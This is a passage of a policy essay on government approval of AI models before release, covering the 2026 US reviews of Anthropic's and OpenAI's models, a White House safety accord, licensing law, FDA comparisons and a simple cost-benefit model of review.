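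The preview began on June 26 with about 20 customers. The administration approved them case by case, and TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* could not establish how customers qualified. OpenAI complied with the request but wrote that such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems.

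CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given the company the green light. A White House official disputed that description: "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that decisions about timing rest entirely with the companies. GPT-5.6 was due for general release on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

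Lutnick had described the Fable case differently, writing in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic was under a legal order, whereas OpenAI had agreed to a request, and the White House could point to that difference. But OpenAI received its request while its main competitor's best models were still under export controls, which must have made it harder to refuse.

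The June order provided for developers and officials to choose early partners together, but not for everyone else to wait until officials were satisfied. Quartz (2026) concluded that the arrangement went beyond the voluntary framework.

### The unpublished August framework

The administration completed the framework in early August and discussed it with AI executives on August 4. The fullest account is Ramkumar's (2026) Wall Street Journal article, *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. The framework asks for testing before release only for closed US models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. That probably covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but possibly not Meta or SpaceX. Companies and officials could disagree about what counts as state of the art.

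US open-weight models are exempt, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Ramkumar describes the exemption as part of an effort to make AI safe without slowing innovation. The exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds. Anthropic could switch Fable off in an evening, but the maker of an open-weight model can't do that once users have their own copies, so a check before release matters more. The threshold for hacking ability would already leave out weaker open-weight models, so they don't need a separate exemption.

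The administration did not publish the framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished in September. Wright (2026), in *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump's Safety Theater Makes No Sense*, attributed this to the June order, but the order classifies only the tests. Officials could have published who should submit a model, how long a review takes and what the developer gets at the end, without revealing the tests.

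Secrecy also affects competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the large companies had read the framework and most open-source developers hadn't. A coalition from the left and the right was calling for its publication. On September 3, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies over how little they had disclosed about their tests, and criticism from the advocacy group Protect Democracy.

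### The September accord and its deadlines

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

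1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems it found.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
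4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord covers more risks than the June order, which concerned only hacking, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

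The commitments had no dates until December 3, when the White House published a timetable. By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a schedule for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline before its auditor examines any models.

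The timetable also leaves the content of the minimum standards undecided. The company hires its own auditor, which may limit the auditor's independence, and the commitments give nobody outside the company the power to stop a release if its controls fail. If an auditor found in February that a model's controls didn't work, the accord would require a report to the board committee, and the company would decide what to do.

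### Whether this was licensing in disguise

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes an FDA for AI, but it argues that the administration created a "licensing system in disguise" that was worse than an open one. If Congress had set up a licensing regime, Cato argues, the government would have had to publish its reasons and let companies and scientists challenge them, and the statute would have limited what officials could do. Instead, Anthropic had to negotiate in private, and the public learned about the Amazon report from journalists.

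The strongest evidence that the review was not simply voluntary came from Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls as head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. S&P Global (2026) reported that at a House hearing in July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the June order. Ramkumar also reported that industry executives thought it would be risky to bypass the review.

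Cato goes further and reads the Fable episode as proof that companies will face retaliation if they don't submit to the tests. The episode doesn't fit that claim very well, because Anthropic had worked with the government on testing before the launch. It is arguably more worrying for developers than Cato suggests, because Anthropic cooperated and still lost access to its own market three days after releasing the model.

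GPT-5.6 went through something close to licensing, because the public had to wait while officials tested the model. Fable's case was closer to a recall, since it was already on sale. Most other models went through neither. In 2026 a developer could release a model unless the government stepped in to prevent it, whereas under licensing a developer must get approval first. For companies that the government never contacted, this was a much lighter burden than a licence.

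The reviews were also faster than the FDA's clearance of UpDoc, the insulin app, which took 85 days. GPT-5.6 waited 13 days and Fable was offline for 19. A small developer might not have done as well, since OpenAI could afford to keep experts in Washington and Anthropic dealt with several departments at once. Two cases are too few to predict how long the next review would take.

Cato's comparison with a statute holds up on predictability. Kessler testified that the letter to Anthropic had needed no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary export licence applications. He also told Representative Pramila Jayapal that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When she asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. Without a published analysis, nobody outside the government can tell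 whether a technical finding or something else drove the decision. The lack of one matters more because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a national security risk in a dispute over AI in warfare.

The administration had serious reasons for acting. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, recalled that Anthropic's chief executive came to Washington in April to warn about an earlier Mythos model. Sacks thought the warning had alarmed everyone but that there was "some truth to it". According to TechSpot, officials believed a staggered release would let intelligence agencies find threats before criminals and hostile governments got the model. Kessler told the committee he didn't think more regulation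 meant more national security.

These reasons support the power to stop a dangerous release quickly. They're less convincing as reasons for secrecy or for using export controls. The letter's restrictions depended on users' nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a French hospital's security team could not.

People who wanted more review also objected. Wright doubted that a voluntary process without clear standards or enforcement would have any real effect. Representative Gregory Meeks complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic asked for the government to have legal power to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". As a large company, Anthropic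 could cope with such a process more easily than a small competitor, but the government might also use that power against it again.

### What a licensing law would have to provide

If Congress gave an agency the power to refuse approval for a model, the agency would normally have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Act would require it to publish proposed rules, consider comments on them, and briefly explain any refusal of an application. Before withdrawing a licence, the agency would usually have to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem, though it could act faster to protect public health or safety. A court could overturn an arbitrary decision.

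Congress can exempt an agency from these duties, and it has largely done so for export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the 1946 Act, including that Act's usual court review. The table compares Anthropic's position with that of a drug company whose application the FDA intends to refuse.

| | Drug company | Anthropic in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
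| Standard | The statute requires adequate tests of safety and substantial evidence that the drug works | No agreed standard for how serious a bypass must be |
| Reasons | The FDA gives its grounds | The letter gave no specific details of the security concern |
| Hearing | The company can ask for one before a final refusal | Private talks with officials |
| Court | Appeal to a federal court of appeals | Constitutional claims, but not the usual review of the decision |

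Whatever exemptions Congress grants, the Fifth Amendment still bars the government from taking a company's property without due process of law, even when it cites national security. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence before the president ordered it to give up its wind farm projects in Oregon. An AI law could follow this approach by keeping the test questions secret but giving the developer its score, the threshold and the unclassified evidence. In a real emergency, officials can generally act before a hearing as long as they hold one promptly afterward.

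Free speech is a more difficult constraint, because it's unclear how far the First Amendment protects an AI model. The nearest precedents are challenges to the government's 1990s rules requiring export licences for encryption software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, an appeals panel held in 1999 that the licensing requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a rule that blocks speech before anyone can hear it. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding. In 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. It's less clear that this protection extends to a model's parameters, because people can read source code but can't usefully read billions of numbers.

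A law copied from the FDA's drug approval rules would be hard to defend in court if judges treated releasing a model as speech and the licence as a form of censorship. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to decide within a short fixed time, to go to court if it wanted to ban the film, and to prove its case there. Drug approval works almost the other way around, because the burden of proof is on the company.

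The Supreme Court is less strict about permits that don't depend on content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about permits for park events, it required adequate standards and a way to seek review in court, but not all the protections it requires for films. Congress could improve a law's chances in court by tying approval to measured abilities, such as breaking into a network, and by barring the agency from considering a model's political opinions. That would also reduce the risk of political retaliation, which Cato considers particularly high for a product that can create expressive content. The law would be easier to defend when applied to the clinic's agent, at least for payments, because sending money to a supplier is much more like conduct than speech.

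### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, whose 2023 framework began with licensing, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. As introduced, it would prohibit developers from deploying the most advanced AI systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The fine would be at least $1 million a day. This comes close to approval before sale, but a developer that took part and handed over the required information could deploy a system even if it tested poorly, unless Congress later added a pass mark.

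A "kill switch" bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in late July 2026 would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Anthropic already had that ability with Fable, and used it within hours of receiving Lutnick's letter. The bill wouldn't require anyone to seek approval. Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

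## The case for and against requiring approval

Requiring approval will stop some harmful products, but it will also delay or refuse some safe ones. Both sides of the AI debate rely heavily on the history of medicine. In 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was considering treating advanced models "just like an FDA drug". The essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* replied that the FDA's own record is the best argument against doing so.

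### Whether buyers can judge safety

Suppose the clinic gets two fake invoices a month and its agent pays one in every 500. On average, the clinic would wait about 20 years to see the mistake. A vendor with 1,000 such clinics would see about four mistakes a month. The vendor can therefore know how safe the agent is long before any buyer does, and it has little reason to tell buyers.

Doctors have a similar problem with drugs. A 1977 article on the Cato Institute's website points out that doctors generally learn little from experience without running large controlled experiments, so they rely heavily on the manufacturer. Sometimes the manufacturer hasn't tested the drug either. Javorsky recounts in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* that in 1937 a badly prepared antibiotic called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, many of them children. Basic tests would have shown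 it was toxic, but no law required them. The next year Congress gave the FDA the power to review drugs before sale.

An AI regulator might not be able to judge safety either, since the harms of the most capable models are much harder to measure than those of drugs. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) observes that even in medicine, it took a century or more to learn what could go wrong with most drugs, and how often. Carpenter also warns of the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to assume that nothing can be worse than the worst that has already happened.

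Carpenter suggests "speculative pathology", in which people and AI models write out detailed scenarios of harm, much as armies hold war games. A regulator could then test for the steps in each scenario. But Carpenter adds that an imagined catastrophe doesn't by itself justify the strictest possible rule, since people can imagine one for almost any technology.

This objection is much stronger for frontier models than for the clinic's agent, because a regulator can send the agent 10,000 fake invoices and count the payments, though this would reveal little about the agent's rarest failures. *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, published by the R Street Institute in 2023, raises an objection about expertise. It argues that AI in transport carries different risks from AI in music, and that existing agencies already know their own industries. That is a good reason to let a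 health agency review the chest-pain feature, but it doesn't show that the feature should go unreviewed.

### Harms that nobody can undo

A lawsuit is a poor substitute for prevention when the vendor can't make up for the harm. If the agent sends $4,000 to a fraudster, the vendor can repay the clinic. But it can't repay a patient who died after the agent told them to wait for an appointment, and a vendor worth $2 million can't pay for a $200 million disaster.

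Thalidomide is the standard example in favor of requiring approval. A German company began selling it in 1957 as a sleeping pill and a treatment for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer in her first month on the job, received the American application in 1960 and refused it because the company hadn't shown that the drug was safe. According to Javorsky, the American licensee made dozens of visits to press her to change her mind. Elsewhere, the drug caused severe physical defects in at least 10,000 children.

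The FDA could keep thalidomide out of American pharmacies because tablets have to cross a border, but AI models can be distributed online. If a US agency refused to approve a model because it was too good at hacking, a foreign developer could publish the parameters of a similar one, and criminals anywhere could download it. Suppose the refused model would have done its harm evenly over 24 months, and an equivalent appears after six. The refusal then prevents at most a quarter of the harm, while American customers lose the product for all 24 months.

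Javorsky concedes that openly available systems would be nearly impossible to regulate, but argues that only a handful of companies can afford to build frontier models. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes to reach foreign developers too by barring countries without a certified system of frontier regulation from importing the most advanced AI chips. Belfield acknowledges that the plan would make much less sense if better algorithms let developers train frontier models with far less computing power. It would also take years of diplomacy, and a country with its own chip industry could ignore it.

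For open-weight models, the argument from irreversible harm conflicts with the argument from competition. These models most need a check before release, but a national rule is least effective for them because users can switch to a foreign model for free. Whether to require approval probably depends on how far ahead domestic developers are. Refusing a model that is two years ahead of any foreign one leaves time to repair vulnerable software, but very little if the lead is two months.

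Some knowledge may be impossible to withdraw even if no model is released. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) assumes that research is irreversible, because people who have learned to build a bomb will always know how. If that is right, approval before sale comes too late to prevent the worst dangers, and a regulator would need to step in before training.

The competition objection is weaker for products like the clinic's agent. The clinic is an American business that buys from vendors, and a regulator can bar an unapproved foreign agent from sale as easily as a domestic one. Some clinics might build their own agent from an open-weight model, but most would rather pay a vendor to maintain one.

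### Evidence and its cost to small firms

Companies usually do more testing when a sale depends on it. Some of the best evidence comes from what drug companies do after approval, when the sale no longer depends on further tests. Carpenter cites a study of the follow-up research that companies promised for drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of 85 commitments, or 31 percent. In a later count covering drugs approved between 2013 and 2016, companies were late on more than 70 percent of commitments and reports.

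These figures are a reason for caution about the FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. A regulator that accepts a promise of monitoring needs a way to suspend sales quickly when the monitoring reports stop coming.

AI companies sometimes produce safety evidence without a law requiring it. Anthropic and OpenAI both let government researchers test models in 2026, although under some pressure. But when testing is voluntary, a company chooses what to test and can stop when the results get awkward.

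Requiring vendors to provide evidence costs small firms more per customer than large ones. If the tests for an office agent cost $500,000, a vendor with 5,000 clinics pays $100 per clinic, while one with 50 pays $10,000. Drug companies faced a similar problem. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that tighter regulation was a major cause of higher costs and risks in drug development, and that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies. Javorsky, who wants an FDA for AI, accepts that the regulatory burden prices out many small drug companies and leaves them dependent on big ones.

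Belfield would address this by limiting scrutiny to models that used more than about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, a threshold that would rise over time. Regulators could then concentrate on five to ten very large companies, for which compliance would be a small fraction of development costs. This works well for model developers but doesn't help the clinic's vendor, which would either fall outside the rule or, if lawmakers extended it to products, still face the $500,000 bill.

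*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes one licence for training large models, another for big data centres, and a third for developers who build applications on a licensed model. The clinic's vendor would need the third. To limit the burden, the regulator would automatically approve an application that closely resembled an existing one and had no significant upgrade in capability.

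Automatic approval would save small vendors a lot of money, but only if they copied somebody else's design. A start-up with a safer way of checking invoices might face the full review because its product was new. Javorsky describes a similar effect in medicine, where companies prefer lower-risk copycat drugs, which make up most approvals.

### Trust and capture

Approval might also help the companies that have to get it. A clinic owner who has read about agents paying fraudsters may refuse to buy any agent, including the good ones. If buyers can see that approved agents are safer, careful vendors gain customers. Javorsky argues that before the FDA, a company that paid for safety tests was at a disadvantage, and that compulsory tests turned this into a "race to the top". Javorsky notes that the United States accounted for nearly 59 percent of the global biotech sector's value in 2021, but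 this is weak evidence because patents, universities and high American drug prices could explain much of the lead.

The economist Sam Peltzman considered the trust argument in a study of the stricter drug rules that Congress passed in 1962. If doctors had badly wanted independent evaluations of new drugs, the rules could have raised demand by more than they raised costs, and companies would have launched more drugs. Instead, companies launched less than half as many as before. So greater trust didn't make up for the cost of those rules, though it might for a cheaper review of products that buyers fear more.

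The agency that grants approval also has to deserve trust. R Street argues that an agency for a single industry is especially likely to end up serving the companies it regulates (known as capture), because both sides prefer not to be disrupted. Large AI companies that help write the first rules could use them to raise their rivals' costs. ControlAI proposes a commission with members from both parties and staggered terms, which would offer some protection. But it also suggests that fees from the regulated companies could fund the agency, which would make its budget depend on a few large developers.

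*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* describes the opposite danger, that regulators will be too cautious. Officials get the blame when an approved drug hurts people, but not for the "invisible graveyard" of patients who died waiting for a drug to be approved. Javorsky agrees that regulators have little incentive to take risks.

The criticisms that a captured agency would approve too much and a frightened one too little can both be right if the agency treats companies differently. Officials may readily approve the tenth product from a developer they know and ask a newcomer for one more study. The government's use of political discretion in 2026 is another reason for a law to set a public standard and a deadline.

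### A simple model of costs and benefits

A short calculation can put delay and harm on the same scale. Let:

- π be the chance that a product is harmful
- s be the share of harmful products that the review catches
- c be the share of safe products that it passes
- T be the delay, in months
- L be the product's market life, in months from the day it would have gone on sale without a review
- B be the monthly benefit of a safe product
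- K be the total harm of a bad one

Without a review, a safe product brings a total benefit of BL. With a review, it has a chance c of going on sale for L−T months, so its average benefit is cB(L−T). The average loss from review is therefore B[T+(1−c)(L−T)]. Every safe product loses the T months of delay, and those the regulator wrongly refuses also lose the remaining L−T months.

The gain is simpler. The review prevents harm K when a product is harmful and the reviewers catch it, which happens with probability πs. Approval therefore pays when:

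πsK > (1−π)B[T+(1−c)(L−T)]

Suppose that 5 percent of products are harmful, and that the review catches 80 percent of the harmful ones and passes 90 percent of the safe ones. The review takes three months, about as long as the FDA took over UpDoc, and products last 24 months. If B is 1, the right side is 0.95 × (3 + 0.1 × 21), or 4.845. The left side is 0.05 × 0.8 × K, or 0.04K. So K must exceed about 121, meaning a bad product must do more than about 121 times as much harm in total as a safe one does good in a month.

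In the clinic example, if 1,000 clinics use the vendor's agent and each saves $1,000 a month, B is $1 million and the harm must exceed $121 million, or $121,000 per clinic. Double bookings and small wrong payments would never cause that much harm, but the chest-pain feature could. If a regulator counts each death as a loss of $10 million, 13 deaths would be enough.

The result depends greatly on how fast someone can withdraw a bad product. If the vendor withdraws it after two months, the harm must exceed about $61 million a month to reach $121 million. If nobody can ever withdraw it, harm accumulates for all 24 months, and about $5 million a month is enough. The second case applies to open-weight models, provided that the review prevents users from getting an equivalent model.

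The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | K must exceed |
|---|---|
| No change | 121 |
| The review takes 1 month | 78 |
| The review takes 12 months | 314 |
| 1 percent of products are harmful | 631 |
| 20 percent of products are harmful | 26 |
| The review catches 40 percent of harmful products | 242 |
| The review passes every safe product | 71 |

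The share of harmful products makes the biggest difference in this table, and it's also the hardest to know in advance. Two people who agree about everything else will disagree about approval if one thinks one office agent in five is dangerous and the other thinks it's one in a hundred. The next section covers the other large unknown, how well tests catch harm.

### What the model leaves out

The model includes only existing products. A vendor that expects a long review may never build its product, and the public then loses the whole benefit. The model also omits the cost of the tests and counts the delay only once, even though a new version of the agent might need another review.

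Other omitted considerations strengthen the case for requiring approval. Instead of refusing a product, reviewers can require changes that make it safer, such as a limit on payments made without confirmation. Customers lose little by waiting for a new agent if last year's is nearly as good. Some vendors would also fix or abandon a dangerous product because they expected reviewers to find the problem.

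However, a cheap review might not deter them. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) analyses this problem for drug trials by comparing the cost of a trial with the revenue from an approved drug. Suppose an application costs the vendor $100,000 and an approved agent would earn it $10 million. In the example above, a harmful product has a 20 percent chance of passing, so a vendor that knows its agent is dangerous can expect $2 million in revenue from an application. Without penalties, the review would have to pass fewer than 1 percent of harmful products to make such applications unprofitable. With heavy fines for hiding test results, a less accurate review could be enough to deter these vendors.

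s should also count only the harm that other safeguards wouldn't have prevented. If fear of lawsuits or the clinic's own payment limit would have stopped half of the harm anyway, s should exclude that half. Approval can also increase harm if it makes people careless. A receptionist who sees that the agent is officially approved may stop checking its payments.

The model's largest gap concerns extreme risks. It requires an average for K, which nobody can calculate for a frontier AI system that might help someone build a biological weapon. The product of a guessed probability and a guessed number of deaths should not settle the matter. For such systems, a regulator would do better to use the inequality in reverse, working out how much harm would justify a given delay and then asking whether harm on that scale is plausible enough to worry about.

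### Progress during the review

Delay matters more in a field that moves quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) track the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. Their organisation, the evaluator METR, reported in November 2026 that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold during a year's delay.

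So during a year-long review, the length of task that AI can do would grow roughly tenfold. If the best models when a developer applied could finish a task that takes a person one day, the best models at the time of the decision could finish one that takes ten days. During a three-month review, the length would grow by a factor of about 1.8.

The trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. A 10 percent error in the doubling time would put a year's growth between about 8 and 13 times, instead of 10. It is less clear what a tenfold increase means. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute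 tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

Fast progress also makes test results out of date. The clinic's agent may be the same a year after its tests, but fraudsters will have newer models to write their fake invoices. A slow review could therefore end in an approval based on tests against attacks that nobody uses any more.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* compares the 10 to 15 years a typical drug needs with the 10 to 15 months many AI models last. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the drug figure runs from discovery to registration and most of that time isn't the FDA's review. But short product lives make any delay worse. In the cost model, a three-month review and its wrongful refusals destroy about a fifth of a safe product's total benefit if the product lasts 24 months, and about a third if it lasts 12. R Street notes that companies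 update some systems weekly or daily, so a rule would have to exempt most updates to be workable.

### What drug regulation shows about both errors

The most influential estimate of what approval costs comes from *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973), which studied the amendments that Congress passed in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster. Until then, the FDA had at most 180 days to refuse a drug as unsafe. The amendments removed the time limit, gave the FDA control over how companies tested drugs on people, and required companies to prove that a drug worked.

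American companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To check whether the industry was running out of ideas, Peltzman built a model from earlier data on prescriptions and spending on doctors. It predicted that companies would have introduced about 41 a year after 1962 if the law had not changed, so he attributed the entire fall to the amendments. A comparison with Britain gives his conclusion some support. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

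Having fewer new drugs would benefit patients if the missing ones were ineffective, so Peltzman examined whether drugs introduced before 1962 had worked. He reasoned that doctors would gradually stop prescribing useless drugs, so demand for them would fall in the years after launch. Demand for the pre-1962 drugs hardly fell. He estimated that a year's new drugs had given patients about $43 million in benefits in their first year, after subtracting what patients paid, and that ineffective ones had wasted only $0.4 million. He put the amendments' net cost to consumers at about $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions. He cautioned that these figures were only orders of magnitude.

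Economists soon disputed the study's methods, and McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a comment, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, in the same journal. One obvious weakness is the study's assumption that doctors learn from experience which drugs work. If the 1977 article is right that they generally don't, steady sales prove very little about whether a drug works.

Peltzman anticipated this objection and looked at which drugs experts chose. California's list of drugs for public assistance patients, which specialists helped compile, included 43 percent of the new drugs from 1946–62 but only 29 percent of those from 1964–70. One wouldn't expect that if the older drugs were mostly worthless. But the specialists often lacked good trials of the older drugs too, so their choices are weaker evidence than they seem.

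For AI, two limits of the study matter more. Peltzman left drug safety out of this paper, so the estimate leaves out any injuries the amendments prevented. The FDA was also already approving drugs for safety before 1962, and had kept thalidomide off the market under the old law. Peltzman therefore measured the cost of making an approval system stricter, mainly by adding proof of effectiveness. His finding is a serious warning against requiring AI vendors to prove that their products are useful, but it is much less relevant to a basic safety review with a deadline.

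More recent evidence also suggests that speed can be very valuable. *Peltzman Revisited* examined two cases in which the FDA lowered barriers. After a 2017 law made it easier to sell generic drugs, more manufacturers entered and prices fell, and these benefits outweighed some reduction in the incentive to develop new drugs. The accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". The vaccines are a special case, since governments spent heavily on them in an emergency and companies still ran large trials, but they show that a regulator can move quickly without giving up trials.

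The evidence on lives is less systematic. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* reports that propranolol, a heart drug, reached the United States three years after Europe, and that delays to it and related drugs caused thousands of deaths a year, but it cites no study for the estimate. The figure of 10,000 children harmed by thalidomide is firmer evidence of the opposite error, allowing a harmful drug to be sold. One famous case of each error isn't enough for a regulator to decide how to balance them, because that depends on how often each error occurs and how much harm it does.

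### Setting the standard by severity

Andrew Lo and colleagues tried to calculate that balance, disease by disease. Drug trials normally allow a drug that doesn't work at most a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to work. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) point out in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* that this threshold is a convention taken from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product loses money rather than lives.

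They assigned a number to the harm from each error. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects, and rejecting a good one leaves them with the disease. The team used US data on death and disability to estimate how severe each disease is, then searched for the trial size and threshold that minimized the expected harm. They also counted patients who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial.

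The FDA's usual standard was too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, put the best threshold for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, about ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, they put it between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, below the usual threshold. The 2015 version of the paper gave 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1 percent for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

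A looser threshold could backfire by changing which drugs companies test. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* suggests setting the threshold at roughly a quarter of the ratio of a trial's cost to the revenue from approval. If the threshold is higher than the ratio itself, companies can profit from testing drugs they expect to fail, and nearly all approved drugs could be useless. On this view, a 25 percent threshold for pancreatic cancer would be risky unless a trial cost a large part of what the drug could earn.

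The FDA has become somewhat more flexible. Its draft guidance lets it agree with a company, in specific contexts, on a trial design without a fixed error rate, according to *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026). The company has to justify the design in other ways, including simulations of many scenarios.

An AI regulator could vary its standard in the same way. In the cost model, suppose a stricter review catches 95 percent of harmful products instead of 80, but passes only 70 percent of safe ones instead of 90. The stricter review is worthwhile only if K exceeds 532. For the clinic's vendor, with a benefit of $1 million a month, this threshold equals $532 million, or 54 deaths. A regulator might reasonably want the stricter review for emergency advice at a thousand clinics, but requiring it for appointment bookings would be absurd. Unlike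 Lo's team, the regulator would have no national statistics to calculate the costs from.

### Economic models of when to wait

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled how fast an economy with many sectors should adopt a new technology while it is still learning about the risks. In their model, the best path was gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. They also found that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption. A more productive technology offers greater benefits, but mistakes with it also do more damage, so it is more important to learn about the risks first.

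That conclusion depends on people learning while they wait. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) considers learning from use instead. If harms show up only when people use AI in the real world, faster adoption generally reveals them sooner, and the case for speed is stronger when society can reverse course. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) found that, in many scenarios, liability after harm works better than restrictions beforehand.

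Both kinds of learning apply to the clinic's agent. The vendor will discover strange double bookings fastest by selling the product, and it can fix them the same day. But it should learn how the agent handles heart attacks before selling the product. Acemoglu and Lensman's model likewise implies that applying one rule to every sector helps but usually isn't enough.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both kinds of learning together. A company decides how far to scale up a technology and can't reverse the decision. It knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator does, but cares too little about the harm or too much about the profit. The regulator caps the scale at each date and adjusts later caps as evidence arrives, either from use or from the passage of time. The company may always scale up more slowly than the caps allow.

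They proved that this "adaptive speed limit" gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately knows and however much its interests differ from society's within the model's assumptions. If the company stays below the cap, society does at least as well as it would if the regulator had steered the technology itself using public information. The speed limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

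Requiring approval before sale is a crude way to limit how widely a product is used. It prevents any deployment during the review and then, if the regulator approves the product, often removes the limit altogether. A regulator could instead let the vendor supply the chest-pain feature to ten clinics, with a nurse reading every reply, and raise the limit to 100 and then 1,000 clinics as results came in. Safe products would reach some patients earlier than under a full ban, and a dangerous one would reach fewer people before anyone noticed the danger. This approach works for software that the vendor hosts, but an open-weight release makes a model available to everyone within a day, so the regulator would have to rely entirely on evidence from before the release.

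## What evidence of safety a developer can give before sale

The cost model is based on the assumption that a review catches 80 percent of harmful products. Whether that is realistic depends on the evidence developers can give reviewers. The table lists the main kinds, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it misses | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's own benchmark results | How often the model answers a fixed set of questions acceptably | Long conversations, and whatever the question writers didn't think of | Ordinary use of the model, plus the questions and answers so that others can check the score |
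| Attacks by outside testers | Whether skilled people can make the product do harm | Accidents in ordinary use, and attacks the testers had no time for | The whole product, with its safeguards on and off, and plenty of computing power |
| Simulated work | What the agent does during a long job with tools | Real people's reactions | The agent, a copy of the workplace and full logs |
| Supervised trials with limited users | What happens with real users while staff check the results | Rare failures, and what happens once the checking stops | Willing customers and their records |
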